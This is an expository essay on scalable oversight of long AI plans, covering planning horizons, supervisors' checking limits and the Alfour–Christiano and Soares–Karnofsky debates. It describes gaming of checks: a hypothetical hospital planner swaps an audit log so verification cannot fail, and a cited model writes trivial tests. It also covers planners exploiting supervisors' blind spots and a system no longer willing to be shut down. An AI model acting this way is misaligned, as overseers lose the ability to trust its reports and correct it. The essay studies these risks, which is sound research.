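# Scalable oversight of plans as planning horizons grow

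## Plans, planning horizons and supervisors

Scalable oversight is the problem of judging work that the judge could not have produced or cannot fully follow. AI safety researchers study it because AI systems increasingly do such work. Much of the experimental research uses single answers, such as a reply to an exam question. A plan is a series of actions meant to reach a goal, in which later actions depend on the results of earlier ones. Plans are harder to judge than single answers because the judge has to assess each action and the combined effect of all of them, often before any have been carried out.

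The planner is the AI system that proposes a plan and often carries it out. The supervisor judges the plan, and can be a person, an AI model, or a person helped by AI models. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026), for instance, defines scalable oversight to cover any evaluator weaker than the system it evaluates, human or not. A planner that can predict further ahead than its supervisor may propose a plan that the supervisor approves and later regrets. To address this, researchers have proposed that supervisors split the plan into parts small enough to check, use AI assistants, or listen to two AI systems argue about the plan, and that developers train planners on a supervisor's advance approval instead of on results.

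### An example: moving a hospital's records

Suppose a hospital asks an AI planner to move its 400,000 patient records from an ageing database to a new one. The plan runs for twelve months, and a committee of managers and clinicians has to approve it.

| Month | Step | Reason the planner gives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | List what the old database holds and set up the new one | The hospital has to know what it is moving |
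| 2 | Replace the detailed audit log with a daily summary | Writing log entries for every record slows the copying |
| 3–8 | Copy the records, department by department | Clinics can stay open |
| 9 | Verify the transfer against the summary | The hospital needs a check before it relies on the new database |
| 10–12 | Move staff across, then erase the old database | Two databases cost more and keep patient data in two places |

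An audit log is a running record of what a system did to each item. This hospital's detailed log gets one entry when a record leaves the old database and another when it reaches the new one. The summary is a daily count of the records that arrived, and the planner's own copying program writes it.

Suppose 1,200 records are lost during copying. The detailed log would show 400,000 departures and 398,800 arrivals, and anyone could use it to list the missing records. The summary adds up to 398,800, which matches the number of records in the new database, so the check in month 9 passes. In general, if N records leave and L of them are lost, the check compares N − L with N − L, so it passes for any L, even if every record is lost.

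Each step has a sensible reason, and a database engineer might well approve any one of them alone. The plan has an interaction flaw, meaning that the fault lies in how two steps combine. The flaw requires no bad intent, since a careless planner could write this plan, and so could one that had learned in training that passing checks is rewarded. The committee would read the same five lines in either case.

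### Three meanings of "horizon"

People use the word "horizon" for at least three different quantities, and can switch between them in an argument about planners without anyone noticing.

One way to measure a planning horizon is in calendar time. The hospital's plan takes a year, which affects its cost and how late a mistake may come to light. But that duration is a poor guide to how hard the plan is to make or judge, since most of months 3 to 8 is spent waiting for copies to finish.

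Another is plan length, the number of steps that depend on one another. Copying the records of thirty departments takes thirty operations but adds little to the length, because copying the cardiology records does not depend on copying the dermatology records. A software agent can take many more dependent steps in an afternoon. *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers on AI agents, similarly defines a task's horizon as the number of sequential decisions, actions or interactions between its start and its completion. It treats horizon as a property of the task, regardless of who attempts it. It criticises the literature for confusing horizon with context length (how much text a model can attend to at once) and with memory that lasts between sessions. It also distinguishes horizon from the task time horizon popularised by the evaluation organisation METR, which is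 the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

The remaining quantity is foresight, which is how far ahead an agent can predict the consequences of actions with a stated accuracy. Supervisors have foresight too. For example, the hospital's committee might correctly predict how a change to the database will affect next week's work nine times in ten, but do little better than guess how it will affect a check seven months away. An agent's world model is whatever it uses to make such predictions. *Thinking Ahead* (2025) defines foresight more broadly, as the ability to model, simulate and evaluate long-range futures, including "what if" cases with several actors. That definition describes the ability well enough, but we need a number to compare a planner's foresight with a supervisor's.

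A task can require a plan that extends much further than the agent can foresee. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, had a language model answer questions by moving through a graph of linked facts, and varied only how the model chose its next move. When it took the link that scored best at each step, accuracy fell quickly as questions required more links. When it first simulated what would follow from each candidate, accuracy fell more slowly. Early moves accounted for most of the loss in accuracy. All the methods did equally well when the researchers forced a correct first move, and all failed when they forced a tempting wrong one. The setting was favorable, since the graph always contained a correct path and the effect of every move was certain.

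*Capability-Gated Planning* (2026) quantifies how plan length relates to look-ahead. In its simulated world, an agent must complete a chain of c construction steps before it can take the precise measurement that answers its question. An agent that looks H steps ahead, including the measurement, reaches the goal exactly when c is smaller than H. At H = 4, it completes a chain of three steps, but it sees no benefit in starting a chain of four and keeps taking cruder measurements that never answer the question. A planner with an added capability term, which does not depend on H, solved every chain in the same experiment, so short look-ahead does not always rule out long plans.

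A language model may be able to write a plan that reaches the goal and still be unable to anticipate how the environment will change along the way (*Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, 2026). A well-written twelve-month plan is therefore weak evidence that the model can foresee what will happen over those twelve months.

### Reward, discounting and reward hacking

Developers train many planners by reinforcement learning. The agent acts, receives a number (the reward) for how well things went, and training makes the actions that led to more reward more likely in future. Because an action can pay off late, training usually counts the later rewards as well, at a reduced rate:

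total = r₀ + γ·r₁ + γ²·r₂ + γ³·r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the present step, r₁ the reward one step later, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. When γ is near 1, distant rewards count almost in full, and when it is 0, training pushes the agent only towards immediate reward.

Suppose the hospital planner earns 100 points if the check in month 9 passes, and γ is 0.9 per month. In month 2, those points are worth 0.9⁷ × 100, or about 48. Suppose also that transfers like this one lose at least a few records half the time. The planner can then expect about 24 points if it keeps the detailed log, because the check passes half the time, and about 48 if it keeps the summary, because the check always passes. Training will therefore favour the summary, even though nobody intended the check to be impossible to fail. If γ were 0, the reward in month 9 would not affect what the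 planner learns to do in month 2.

This is reward hacking, which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, describe as achieving a high reward in a way the system's designer would not want if they understood it. In the standard illustration, from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) imagined a cleaning robot that earns reward for an office free of messes and disables its own vision so that it finds none. Unlike the robot, which needs only one act, the hospital's planner needs two that work together, which Farquhar and colleagues call multi-step reward hacking. They also produced a similar case in a small laboratory experiment, where a language model that had to write the tests for its own code learned to write tests with the same correct output every time, which made them trivial to pass.

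### What scalable oversight covers

In 2016 Amodei and colleagues used "scalable oversight" for the problem of supervising a system when the designer knows what good behaviour is, or can ask somebody, but lacks the resources to ask often. In their example, a robot should throw away candy wrappers and set aside stray cellphones, but can only occasionally ask people whether they have lost anything. By 2022 the emphasis had moved to the supervisor's ability. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) defines scalable oversight as the problem of supervising systems that may outperform us on most of the relevant skills. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025) similarly refers to tasks too complex for people to understand and verify directly.

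The older concern about the volume of review remains. An essay, *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem*, argues that with the first very powerful systems, people will usually be able to understand any one action if they spend long enough on it, but there will be far too many actions to review this way. The discussion beneath it gives the example of an AI system that submits a code change. The reviewer has to rate the change and decide whether it opens a security hole, which requires judging how good the change is but not knowing the best way to write it. Review can also cause delays, since agents may sit idle while they wait for a verdict. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) identifies both problems, agents that act faster than a person can review and agents that work outside the reviewer's expertise.

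If the members of the hospital's committee lack time, the hospital can hire more of them. If they do not understand what an audit log does, adding members who don't understand it either will not help, and the committee will probably turn to another AI system for advice. *Confirmation bias* (2025) calls this a dependency trap, in which people want AI help where their own judgment is weak but need judgment to know whether the help is reliable.

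In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) aim for a verdict as good as that of a human who understood all of the system's reasons for its output and had unlimited time to reflect. Current practice is far from this. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds progress in limited scenarios, but no documented case of a leading AI laboratory using scalable oversight protocols in production.

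### Judging a plan before execution and after it

Before execution, a supervisor must predict a plan's effects from the plan alone, but the plan has not yet caused any harm, and the supervisor can change a step by editing a line of text. After execution, the supervisor can see the results, but any harm from the plan may already have happened.

Predictions can be too pessimistic as well as too optimistic. When AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played the grandmaster Lee Sedol, its 37th move in the second game looked like a blunder to top players, who understood after the game that it was brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues use the case to show that a human overseer could not have predicted the move's value, and an overseer with a veto would presumably have rejected it. But Go is unusual because the end of the game shows beyond dispute who won.

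The hospital has no such referee. In month 9 the committee receives the result "transfer verified", which is worthless because of what the planner did in month 2. A doctor discovers the loss, perhaps in month 14, on opening a file and finding no allergy note, and by then the old database is gone. Waiting for results helps only if they can still reveal the fault. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that monitoring run independently of the agent and not rely on its own reporting, and that logs allow people to reconstruct what an agent did. The hospital's summary meets neither recommendation. The Consensus also cites OpenAI's remark that incidents may result "from the specific order and combination of tool calls", where a tool call is one use of a program by an agent.

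Even an accurate result is weak evidence about a long plan. Chen and colleagues find throughout their survey that a single pass or fail at the end becomes less informative as the number of steps grows. The committee in month 14 knows that something went wrong during the year but knows little about where it happened.

Judging afterwards is no use for some harms. Shah and colleagues accept "observe and mitigate" (release in stages, watch, repair) for most risks but reject it for harms on the scale of humanity. They cite the Manhattan Project scientists, who worried that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere and had to rule that out by theory. They also suggest training AI systems to check with the user before any important and irreversible action. Under that rule, the hospital planner would stop and ask before erasing the old database. It might well not stop in month 2, because swapping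 one log for another looks minor and easy to undo, even though nobody can later recover entries that the system never wrote.

Researchers want to test oversight methods against outcomes without causing real harm. Bowman and colleagues use sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that knows more than they do, and experts grade the outcome only at the end. The experts' grades substitute for real-world consequences. For a plan like the hospital's, the experts would have to be able to tell what happens in month 9.

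Judging a plan in advance also requires a written plan. *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (2026) contrasts agents that write out a complete sequence of actions before acting with agents that choose each step based on the results of the previous ones. Step-by-step agents are widely used because they adapt well to surprises. If the hospital used one, the committee would see a request in month 2 to simplify a log, with no written plan for month 9 to compare it with. An agent that starts from a complete plan may also replan when a step fails, and the committee would have approved only the original plan.

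Developers also have to choose when to judge actions in training. They can use an outcome-based reward, computed from what happened after the planner acted. Or they can use approval, the supervisor's prediction of how useful an action will be, made before its results are known. Because approval is a prediction, it gets less accurate as plans get longer. A supervisor's checking horizon is the length of the longest plan the supervisor can judge with a stated accuracy.

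## The argument that a planner will outrun its supervisor

A short checking horizon matters most when the planner can plan further ahead. Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company, raised a short version of this worry with Paul Christiano, founder of the non-profit Alignment Research Center (ARC), in a Slack debate on 11 December 2022. The transcript appeared as *Christiano (ARC) and GA (Conjecture) Discuss Alignment Cruxes*.

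Christiano sketched a way to supervise a planner in which people evaluate a random sample of its decisions with the help of AI assistants. If the evaluations are good enough, any action that the planner knows people would dislike on reflection earns a low reward, so training produces a planner that tries to act well. Alfour asked how this could work for plans that are too dangerous to try out, and offered a thought experiment.

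In Alfour's scenario, a supervisor made up of people and an AI model is good at evaluating plans up to one day ahead. Under its supervision, a planner learns to avoid plans that turn out badly within a day, or perhaps even within a week. The planner then gains a new capability that lets it plan years ahead. It recommends a plan that is bad over that longer period, the supervisor approves it, and everyone suffers the result. Alfour wanted to know where Christiano thought the argument went wrong, and said he did not mean it as a refutation.

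### The premises

We can restate the thought experiment as an argument with four premises:

1. The supervisor's verdicts are reliable for plans up to its checking horizon and unreliable for longer ones.
2. The planner's foresight grows well past that horizon.
3. The supervisor's checking horizon does not grow to match.
4. The planner uses the gap to propose a plan that the supervisor would reject if it understood it.

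The conclusion is that the supervisor approves such a plan.

The premise about the checking horizon concerns the supervisor's ability, which needs a unit of measurement. Alfour used calendar time, which is a poor guide to how hard a plan is to judge. The thought experiment works only if the longer plan also has more steps that depend on one another, or requires predictions that are harder to make. A supervisor might be better at judging short plans because its mistakes on them can be found and corrected sooner. Anyone can test a verdict on a one-day plan by waiting a day, but few developers will wait three years to test a verdict on a three-year plan.

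The claim that the planner's foresight grows concerns the planner's ability to predict, and not merely its ability to write long plans.

The last of Alfour's five steps, where the supervisor approves the plan, relies on an unstated assumption that the supervisor does not improve. This assumption is natural for a committee of people working without AI, because human foresight changes slowly. But Alfour's supervisor includes an AI model, and whatever improves the planner might improve that model too.

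The last premise is mainly that the planner will use its advantage to do something the supervisor would object to. On the strong reading, the planner has aims of its own and conceals them. A weaker reading requires only that the planner submit whichever plan it expects the supervisor to like best. Suppose it drafts 1,000 three-year plans, and ten of them have a flaw that the supervisor cannot see and that makes them look cheaper than any sound plan. The planner will submit a flawed plan every time, even with no wish to mislead anyone, whereas a planner that picked at random would do so one time in a hundred.

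Alfour himself allowed that the planner might learn to avoid bad plans over a week even if its supervisor could check only a day. Its good behaviour would then extend seven times further than the checking. Anyone who accepts this and still expects bad plans over longer horizons has to explain why good behaviour would carry over from a day to a week but not from a week to a year.

The conclusion does not quite follow from the four premises, because a supervisor that knew its own checking horizon could refuse every plan beyond it. The argument also requires that the supervisor misjudges its limits or has some reason to approve plans it cannot judge. It could easily have such a reason, since refusing all long plans would exclude many good ones. Alfour had in mind plans that people would badly want, such as one to end the period in which AI poses an acute risk to humanity.

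### Christiano's demand for a mechanism

Christiano replied that he did not think the thought experiment was "even wrong". He wrote that the "magic" was in the step where the AI changes so that it has new capabilities and uses them to kill you, with no account of how this happens. Alfour took him to mean the third step, where the planner learns to plan years ahead, but the objection also covers the planner's inclination to harm people. Christiano said Alfour was claiming to have reasons why the planner would gain the ability to plan far ahead, why it would be inclined to use that ability against people, and why no similar mechanism could help a supervisor. He asked for one example.

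Alfour asked how the supervisor could get better at evaluating decisions without acting on them. Christiano asked in reply how the planner learns to plan a year ahead without carrying out year-long plans. Whatever the answer, he said, he would try to explain why the same mechanism could work for the supervising AI. He had said a little earlier that neither a safe nor an unsafe AI would have practical experience of world-destroying plans.

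Christiano also offered some candidate mechanisms of his own. One is deductive reasoning, or working out what must follow from known facts. In the hospital's case, a system could deduce from the plan alone that the final check cannot detect a lost record, whether the check happens in a week or in seven months. Another is planning against one's own predictions. The planner tests candidate actions on its world model and keeps those with the best predicted results, so any improvement in the world model also improves its plans. A third is a procedure that a system learns by repeating it N times and can then repeat more than N times, as a child who has learned to add three-digit numbers can add thirty-digit ones. Christiano said he could list dozens of these but did not think any of them would answer Alfour's general question.

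Alfour's own candidate was reinforcement learning on real tasks of growing difficulty. He suggested that the model eventually learns enough rules of thumb to develop general intelligence, which it uses to invent more rules faster, without having to store them in its weights, and then "unpredictability ensues". Christiano disliked the concept of general intelligence and preferred to speak of particular behaviours, such as thinking up new strategies, testing them and keeping the best. He said that the story still had a step that amounted to "and then a miracle occurs". He also doubted that anything in it would help a planner without also helping a supervisor.

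In a discussion of a different kind of change, in how a model represents information, Christiano said that if such changes happen often, researchers can study them now, and that if one happens only once, he would ask why and when. We can ask the same about a planner's foresight. If it grows in small steps, developers can measure the supervisor's checking horizon after each step and stop when it falls behind the planner's. A single jump from one day to several years would give them no such chance, but anyone who argues that this will happen needs to give a reason to expect the jump.

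The objection shows that Alfour's argument is incomplete, but not that its conclusion is false. The sequence he describes is coherent, so we cannot infer from a supervisor's good judgment of one-day plans that it will judge three-year plans well. But the sequence's coherence does not tell us how likely it is. Christiano had already allowed that supervision might fail, and had named evaluations that are not good enough as one of the two most important ways his own scheme could go wrong.

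### Soares's "capabilities well"

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason to expect a jump. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), he predicts that some AI system will begin to work well far outside its training conditions, and will master fields such as physics and bioengineering without specific training for its most skilled feats. He calls this a "sharp left turn".

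Soares explains this by arguing that good thinking forms something like an attractor, the capabilities well. Many different training tasks teach a system the same lessons about how to think accurately and usefully, because a simple logical structure underlies those lessons, just as arithmetic underlies countless facts about sharing out apples. A system trained far enough will slide into the well. But any goal is compatible with good thinking, and Soares sees no comparable force that pulls a system's goals towards the ones its developers prefer. He imagines a laboratory that has trained a system to let operators remove it from a game, to refrain from strip-mining in *Minecraft*, and to answer moral questions correctly. When the system takes the turn, its training against wishful thinking still works, but it is no longer willing to be shut down.

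If Soares is right, the planner's foresight can grow a great deal without training on long plans, and we have some reason to fear how the planner will use it. His attractor argument gives much less support to the claim that the supervisor stays behind, because an attractor that draws in planners should draw in a supervising AI model too, if developers train it in a similar way. Soares could answer that the attractor doesn't constrain the supervising model's goals either, so the model might notice the flaw in a plan and have no reason to report it. This is a serious worry, but it differs from Alfour's, in which the supervisor fails because it does not understand the plan.

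Soares used the idea of a capabilities well again in a follow-up post, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), and Christiano raised much the same objection he had made to Alfour. He did not find the idea helpful until someone described what the well looked like, why it posed problems that ordinary training did not, and why particular safety methods would fail to keep up with it. Researchers at ARC, he said, write down specific ways a system's abilities might extend far beyond its training. It might have a causal model of the world that holds up in new conditions, reason validly through longer chains of deduction, or go on learning by trial and error after its release. They then ask whether a given safety method would extend as well. He said some of the cases raised real problems, but none looked like a dealbreaker.

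Christiano does more than ask for a mechanism. He proposes mechanisms himself and examines them, though he can only examine those that somebody has thought of. John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objected that finding a faithful concrete version of the problem might be the hard part, so anyone who works only on concrete versions will miss it. Christiano replied that by "concrete" he did not mean formal. He said a few examples of particular methods failing would be enough, and any real pattern behind such failures should have instances. He compared himself to a cryptographer who fixes a known attack while a sceptic complains that the real difficulty is that security is hard.

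### Karnofsky's attempt at a training story

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tried to get a more detailed story from Soares. His *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023) describes a training process he chose because it seemed relatively safe. Developers scale up the language model GPT-3 about a thousandfold and train it to predict text. They then use a very small amount of reinforcement learning, about ten episodes, to make it act exactly as a certain alignment researcher would (Alice, in the worked example).

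At first the model learns shallow patterns, such as that Alice likes blue, or that when she finishes examining one neuron in a network she starts on another. Once it has learned these, it can predict Alice better only by predicting what she does when she is stuck on a problem that nobody has faced before. Soares thinks the model may then acquire habits that serve almost any goal, such as gaining more options, removing obstacles, and reflecting on what it is really trying to do. If it doesn't, he thinks it will wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding a neuron it has already decoded, and be useless for research.

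The model would also have to learn to avoid obviously dangerous actions, and Soares expects this to take far more training. Human text is full of people gaining options and removing obstacles, but it has much less that would help distinguish a decent person from a schemer who behaves well because misbehaving would bring no benefit. Mistakes in gaining options and removing obstacles also tend to correct themselves, since the model can detect that it is not making progress, but nothing similar corrects a faulty sense of what is off limits.

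Soares broadly endorsed this summary. Karnofsky warned that it was "not really possible to give a real mechanistic explanation" and that he could offer only a rough sketch. The sketch is still much more specific than the well, because it identifies which patterns gain strength and what data strengthens them. But the exchange does not address the supervisor's checking horizon. Karnofsky lists the likelihood of a massive capabilities gap between AI systems and their supervisors as a separate disagreement with Soares.

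Karnofsky was not persuaded that research requires so much reflection, and he suspected that a system could do excellent alignment research while being "dumb in many ways". He put Soares's confidence at about 85% and thought somebody might reasonably reach perhaps 70% after considering the question much more. Soares said his confidence came from a game he plays against himself, in which one side proposes a way for the model to go wrong and the other looks for training data that would have prevented it. The game is a careful way to think, but nobody else can inspect its results.

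Karnofsky and Soares agreed to look for evidence. Karnofsky thought Soares should change his mind if AI systems that were trained much as in 2023, and still seemed silly in many ways, produced really useful alignment research. Karnofsky would change his own mind if AI systems often led work as interesting as an average paper in *Science* or *Nature* while nothing comparable appeared in alignment. Soares was less hopeful that the evidence would be clear, because he and others disagree about which alignment research is any good.

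### Why an unexplained gain may still be likely

Soares told Karnofsky that his high confidence in disaster from AI came from "doom being disjunctive", meaning that there are many separate ways for things to go wrong, and did not rest on any one claim. Similarly, engineers often cannot say which part of a machine will break first, but are right to expect a breakdown.

Christiano's list of mechanisms can be used in the same way. Suppose a planner's foresight could grow in four independent ways, each with a 30% chance of working. The chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.7⁴, or about 76%. With the dozens of mechanisms Christiano said he could list, each could be quite improbable and the chance that at least one works would still be high. So it seems that Alfour did not need to name a mechanism to claim that planners' foresight will probably grow.

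For a planner to outrun its supervisor, it must improve in ways the supervisor cannot match. Suppose there are four independent mechanisms by which the planner might improve, each with a 30% chance of working. Suppose also that for each one that works, there is a 10% chance that the supervisor cannot use it. The chance that the planner gains something the supervisor cannot share is then 1 − 0.97⁴, or about 11%. These numbers are invented, and others could give a much higher total. A supervisor might also be able to use a mechanism but adopt it a year late. Still, a long list of mechanisms is much better evidence that the planner will improve than that the supervisor will be left behind.

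The lack of an explanation is also no reason to dismiss a gain. People have often measured an improvement before they understood it. Researchers plotted how a language model's errors fall as its size and training data increase well before they could say what the larger models were doing differently. METR's task time horizon would likewise show a gain whatever its cause. Soares gives the example of humans, who landed on the Moon although natural selection never selected anyone for rocket engineering. An observer who charted the speed, altitude and cargo capacity of animals would have seen the curves bend sharply when humans began to build machines, even without a theory of human intelligence.

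The example does answer Christiano's question about how anything could learn to make long plans without practising them, since humans evidently did. It is weaker as evidence about AI. Soares reports the usual replies, including that natural selection did not optimise very intelligently and that the decisive change was the invention of culture. *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), a review of the debate, lists later replies, including an essay by Quintin Pope whose title states that evolution provides no evidence for a sharp left turn. If culture was decisive, the mechanism was one that people could share with one another, and perhaps with a supervisor.

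Christiano's argument also has a gap. He offered to explain, for any mechanism Alfour might name, why a supervisor could use it too. A developer relying on this argument for safety would need such an explanation to hold for every mechanism that actually occurs, including those nobody has named, and one exception would be enough for Alfour's argument.

### Four questions to ask of a claimed gain

When somebody claims that planners will come to see much further than they do now, it is worth asking:

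1. What process inside the planner, or in how it uses its tools, changes?
2. What data or training produces the change?
3. What measurement would show that it has happened?
4. Could a supervisor use the same thing?

A claim that fails some of these may still be true, for the reasons just given. But the answers determine what a developer can do about it. Someone who knows what data produces a gain can look for it in smaller models, and someone who has a measurement can repeat it after each round of training. The claims in this section fare rather differently:

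| Claim | What changes | What produces it | What would show it | Could a supervisor use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alfour's thought experiment | "A new capability" | No answer | No answer | No answer |
| Alfour's later suggestion | Rules of thumb for inventing more rules of thumb | Reinforcement learning on harder and harder real tasks | No answer | Alfour doubts it, Christiano sees no obstacle |
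| Soares's capabilities well | General habits of accurate and useful thinking | Many different training tasks | Strong performance in fields far outside its training | No answer |
| Karnofsky's sketch of Soares's view | Habits of reflecting, gaining options and removing obstacles | Predicting people who face new problems | Alignment research that pushes past the current frontier | No answer |
| Christiano's repeated procedure | The planner repeats a learned step more times | Training on shorter chains of steps | Accuracy on chains longer than those in training | Yes, if it can run the same procedure |

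The column about the supervisor has the fewest entries, although whether a gain in foresight opens a gap depends on the supervisor. It can also depend on ordinary facts, such as how the planner gained its foresight and who holds the data. If the hospital's planner predicts further ahead because it simulates more steps of the transfer, the committee could have an AI model run the same simulation and ask it what happens to the records in month 9. If the planner predicts further ahead because it has learned from ten thousand earlier transfers, and only the company that sold it has the logs, the committee would have to ask the company.

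## What has to improve for a planner to see further

A planner might become able to handle longer plans because it makes fewer mistakes per step, repairs more of them, predicts the effects of its actions more accurately, considers more possible futures, or has trained on longer tasks. Researchers have measured each of these, mostly in simple artificial settings where they can change one factor at a time.

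### Mistakes per step

Suppose a planner gets each step wrong with probability e, regardless of what happened earlier, and one wrong step ruins the plan. The chance that it completes H steps is then

success = (1 − e)^H

Setting the probability of success to one half gives a plan length of H = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − e), which is about 0.69/e when the per-step error rate e is small. Halving the error rate therefore roughly doubles the length. At an error rate of 1%, the planner completes a plan of about 69 steps half the time. At 0.5% it manages about 138 steps, and at 0.1% about 693.

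*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives the formula for any success rate and uses it to explain why tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. A model that improves from 99% to 99.5% accuracy per step can complete plans twice as long. The next doubling takes a gain of a quarter of a percentage point, and the one after that an eighth. Judged only by accuracy on single steps, improvement would seem to have nearly stopped, while the length of plan the model could complete kept doubling.

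Success half the time is a low standard, and a hospital would want much better odds. The same formula gives these lengths, in steps:

| Error rate per step | Succeeds 50% of the time | 80% | 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.5% | 138 | 45 | 2 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |

The formula underestimates the horizon of a planner that notices and repairs its mistakes. If the planner makes a mistake on 1% of steps but repairs nine out of ten in time, its effective error rate is 0.1%, and it reaches 693 steps even though it makes mistakes just as often. The formula overestimates the horizon when plans can have interaction flaws like the hospital's, which can ruin a plan that contains no wrong step.

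### When one mistake leads to another

The formula also assumes that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. Sinha and colleagues tested this with a task in which they supplied the plan, so the model only had to carry it out. They gave a language model a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a whole number between −99 and 99. In each turn they named one word, and the model had to look up its number and add it to a running total. Of the seven open models they tried, all but the two smallest got the first turn right almost every time. But even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If errors were independent, that would require an average error rate of about 4.5% per turn, far above its rate on the first turn.

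Accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues rewrote the models' earlier answers so that a chosen share were wrong. When every earlier answer was correct, accuracy at turn 100 was still somewhat lower than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning. Much of a language model's training consists of predicting how a text is likely to continue, and a text with a run of mistakes is likely to continue with more. Conversation length barely affected models with over 200 billion parameters, but self-conditioning affected them too.

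Models trained to reason at length before answering did not show the effect, even when all their earlier answers were wrong. This may be because their written reasoning did not refer back to those answers. In another test, the researchers named many words in a single turn and measured the longest list a model could add up with at least 80% accuracy. OpenAI's GPT-5 managed 2,176 words, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 managed 432 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro managed 120, while large models that answered without reasoning managed at most six. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. But a model could in theory add the numbers in any order or several at once, so adding up 2,176 words may not require a plan 2,176 steps long.

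On realistic tasks, the error rate can instead appear to fall. *5 Hypotheses for Why Models Fail on Long Tasks*, an essay whose author has worked at METR, reports that failure rates fitted to agents' runs decline as the task goes on. This could happen without agents becoming more reliable as they work, because riskier tasks tend to fail early and drop out. Suppose that half of all tasks carry a constant 5% risk of failure at each step and the other half a constant 0.1% risk. The average risk at the first step is 2.55%. After 60 steps, fewer than one in twenty of the risky tasks are still running, and the average risk among the remaining tasks is 0.33%. A curve fitted to many different tasks therefore cannot show on its own whether any single run is getting safer.

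### Errors in the world model

A planner can carry out every step correctly and still fail because it expected the steps to have different effects. The simulation lemma, a standard result in reinforcement learning, limits how much harm an inaccurate world model can do. Here is one version. Suppose that in every situation, and for every action, the chance that the model assigns to any set of next situations is within ε of the true chance. Suppose also that the planner earns between 0 and 1 points at each step and that the model has the points right. Then for any way of acting, the total that the model predicts over H steps differs from the true expected total by at most

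ε · H(H − 1) / 2

At each step, the imagined future has at most an ε chance of diverging from the real one, so the chance that they have diverged after t steps is at most tε. Once they have, the model may be wrong by up to one point at every later step. Summing tε over steps 0 to H − 1 gives the bound.

With ε at 1%, the prediction for a 10-step plan is off by at most 0.45 points out of a possible 10. For a 100-step plan the limit is 49.5 points out of 100, which rules out very little. A plan ten times as long can have an error over a hundred times as large. This is the worst case. Errors do much less harm when they cancel out or affect things the planner earns no points for.

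A planner with a poor model may do better by looking less far ahead. Nan Jiang and co-authors showed in 2015 that when a planner's model comes from limited data, planning with a smaller discount factor than the one used to judge the results can work better. They compared this to overfitting, where a flexible statistical method fits noise in its data. With a longer horizon, more policies could be best under some model, so the planner is more likely to choose one that looks best only because of its model's mistakes.

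The lemma can be used to estimate how far ahead a planner should look. With a discount factor γ, rewards matter for roughly h = 1/(1 − γ) steps. Suppose the task has an h of 100 and the planner uses a smaller h. The planner can lose up to 100 − h points by neglecting distant rewards, and up to 2ε · h(h − 1) more because the model may overrate the chosen plan and underrate the best one. The sum is smallest when h is about 1/(4ε), which is 25 steps if ε is 1% and 50 steps if ε is 0.5%. Halving the model's error therefore doubles the best horizon. The possible loss at 25 steps is still 87 points out of 100, so the calculation is a guide to how the best horizon changes with model error, not to how well the planner will do.

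Researchers see a similar limit in world models that planners learn from experience. *HaM-World* (2026) explains that when a planner feeds its model's predictions back in to make the next ones, the predicted situations may grow more alike until the planner cannot tell its options apart, or they may move outside the model's training data, where its reward estimates are unreliable. In the paper's tests on simulated robots, the best planning horizon was between 6 and 14 steps. Planning 20 steps ahead gave worse results on three of four tasks and took roughly three to five times as much computation.

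A language model acting as an agent has to track the present as well as predict the future. Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, studied when this fails. They built three simulated environments: rooms with locked doors, a workflow in which software tools need one another's outputs, and a puzzle about moving objects between containers. At each step the agent wrote down what it believed about the state of the world, chose an action, and updated its notes after seeing the result. The simulator held the true state, so the researchers could compare the agent's notes with it throughout.

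They then varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions linked them, with 100 runs at each of 16 combinations and a limit of 40 steps. They call the result a phase diagram, a grid with a region where the agent almost always succeeds, a region where it almost always fails and a narrow band between them. In the object puzzle, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 succeeded in every run with 5 things to track and in none with 20 or more. A finer scan placed its drop at about 14, compared with about 10 for Meta's Llama-3 70B, about 16 for OpenAI's GPT-4o and about 19 for the smaller GPT-4o mini. Song and Cai conclude that stronger models reach the drop later, but that does not fit well with GPT-4o mini reaching it later than both GPT-4o and the newer Claude Haiku 4.5.

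The researchers take the sharp drop in success as evidence against a gradual build-up of errors. I think this inference is weak, because independent errors can also produce a steep fall. Over 40 steps, an error rate of 0.5% per step gives 82% success, 2% gives 45%, and 5% gives 13%. If the error rate rose smoothly with the number of things to track, success could still fall sharply. The researchers also chose the object puzzle for their main tests partly because a pilot had shown a large drop there.

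The order in which errors appeared is better evidence. In 71% to 78% of failed runs near the drop, the agent's notes went wrong before its first invalid action, usually by two steps. The action came first in at most 3%. The notes matched the true state 79% to 88% of the time three steps before the first invalid action, but only 37% to 46% of the time when it occurred. In these environments, at least, many invalid actions followed from a mistaken picture of the world.

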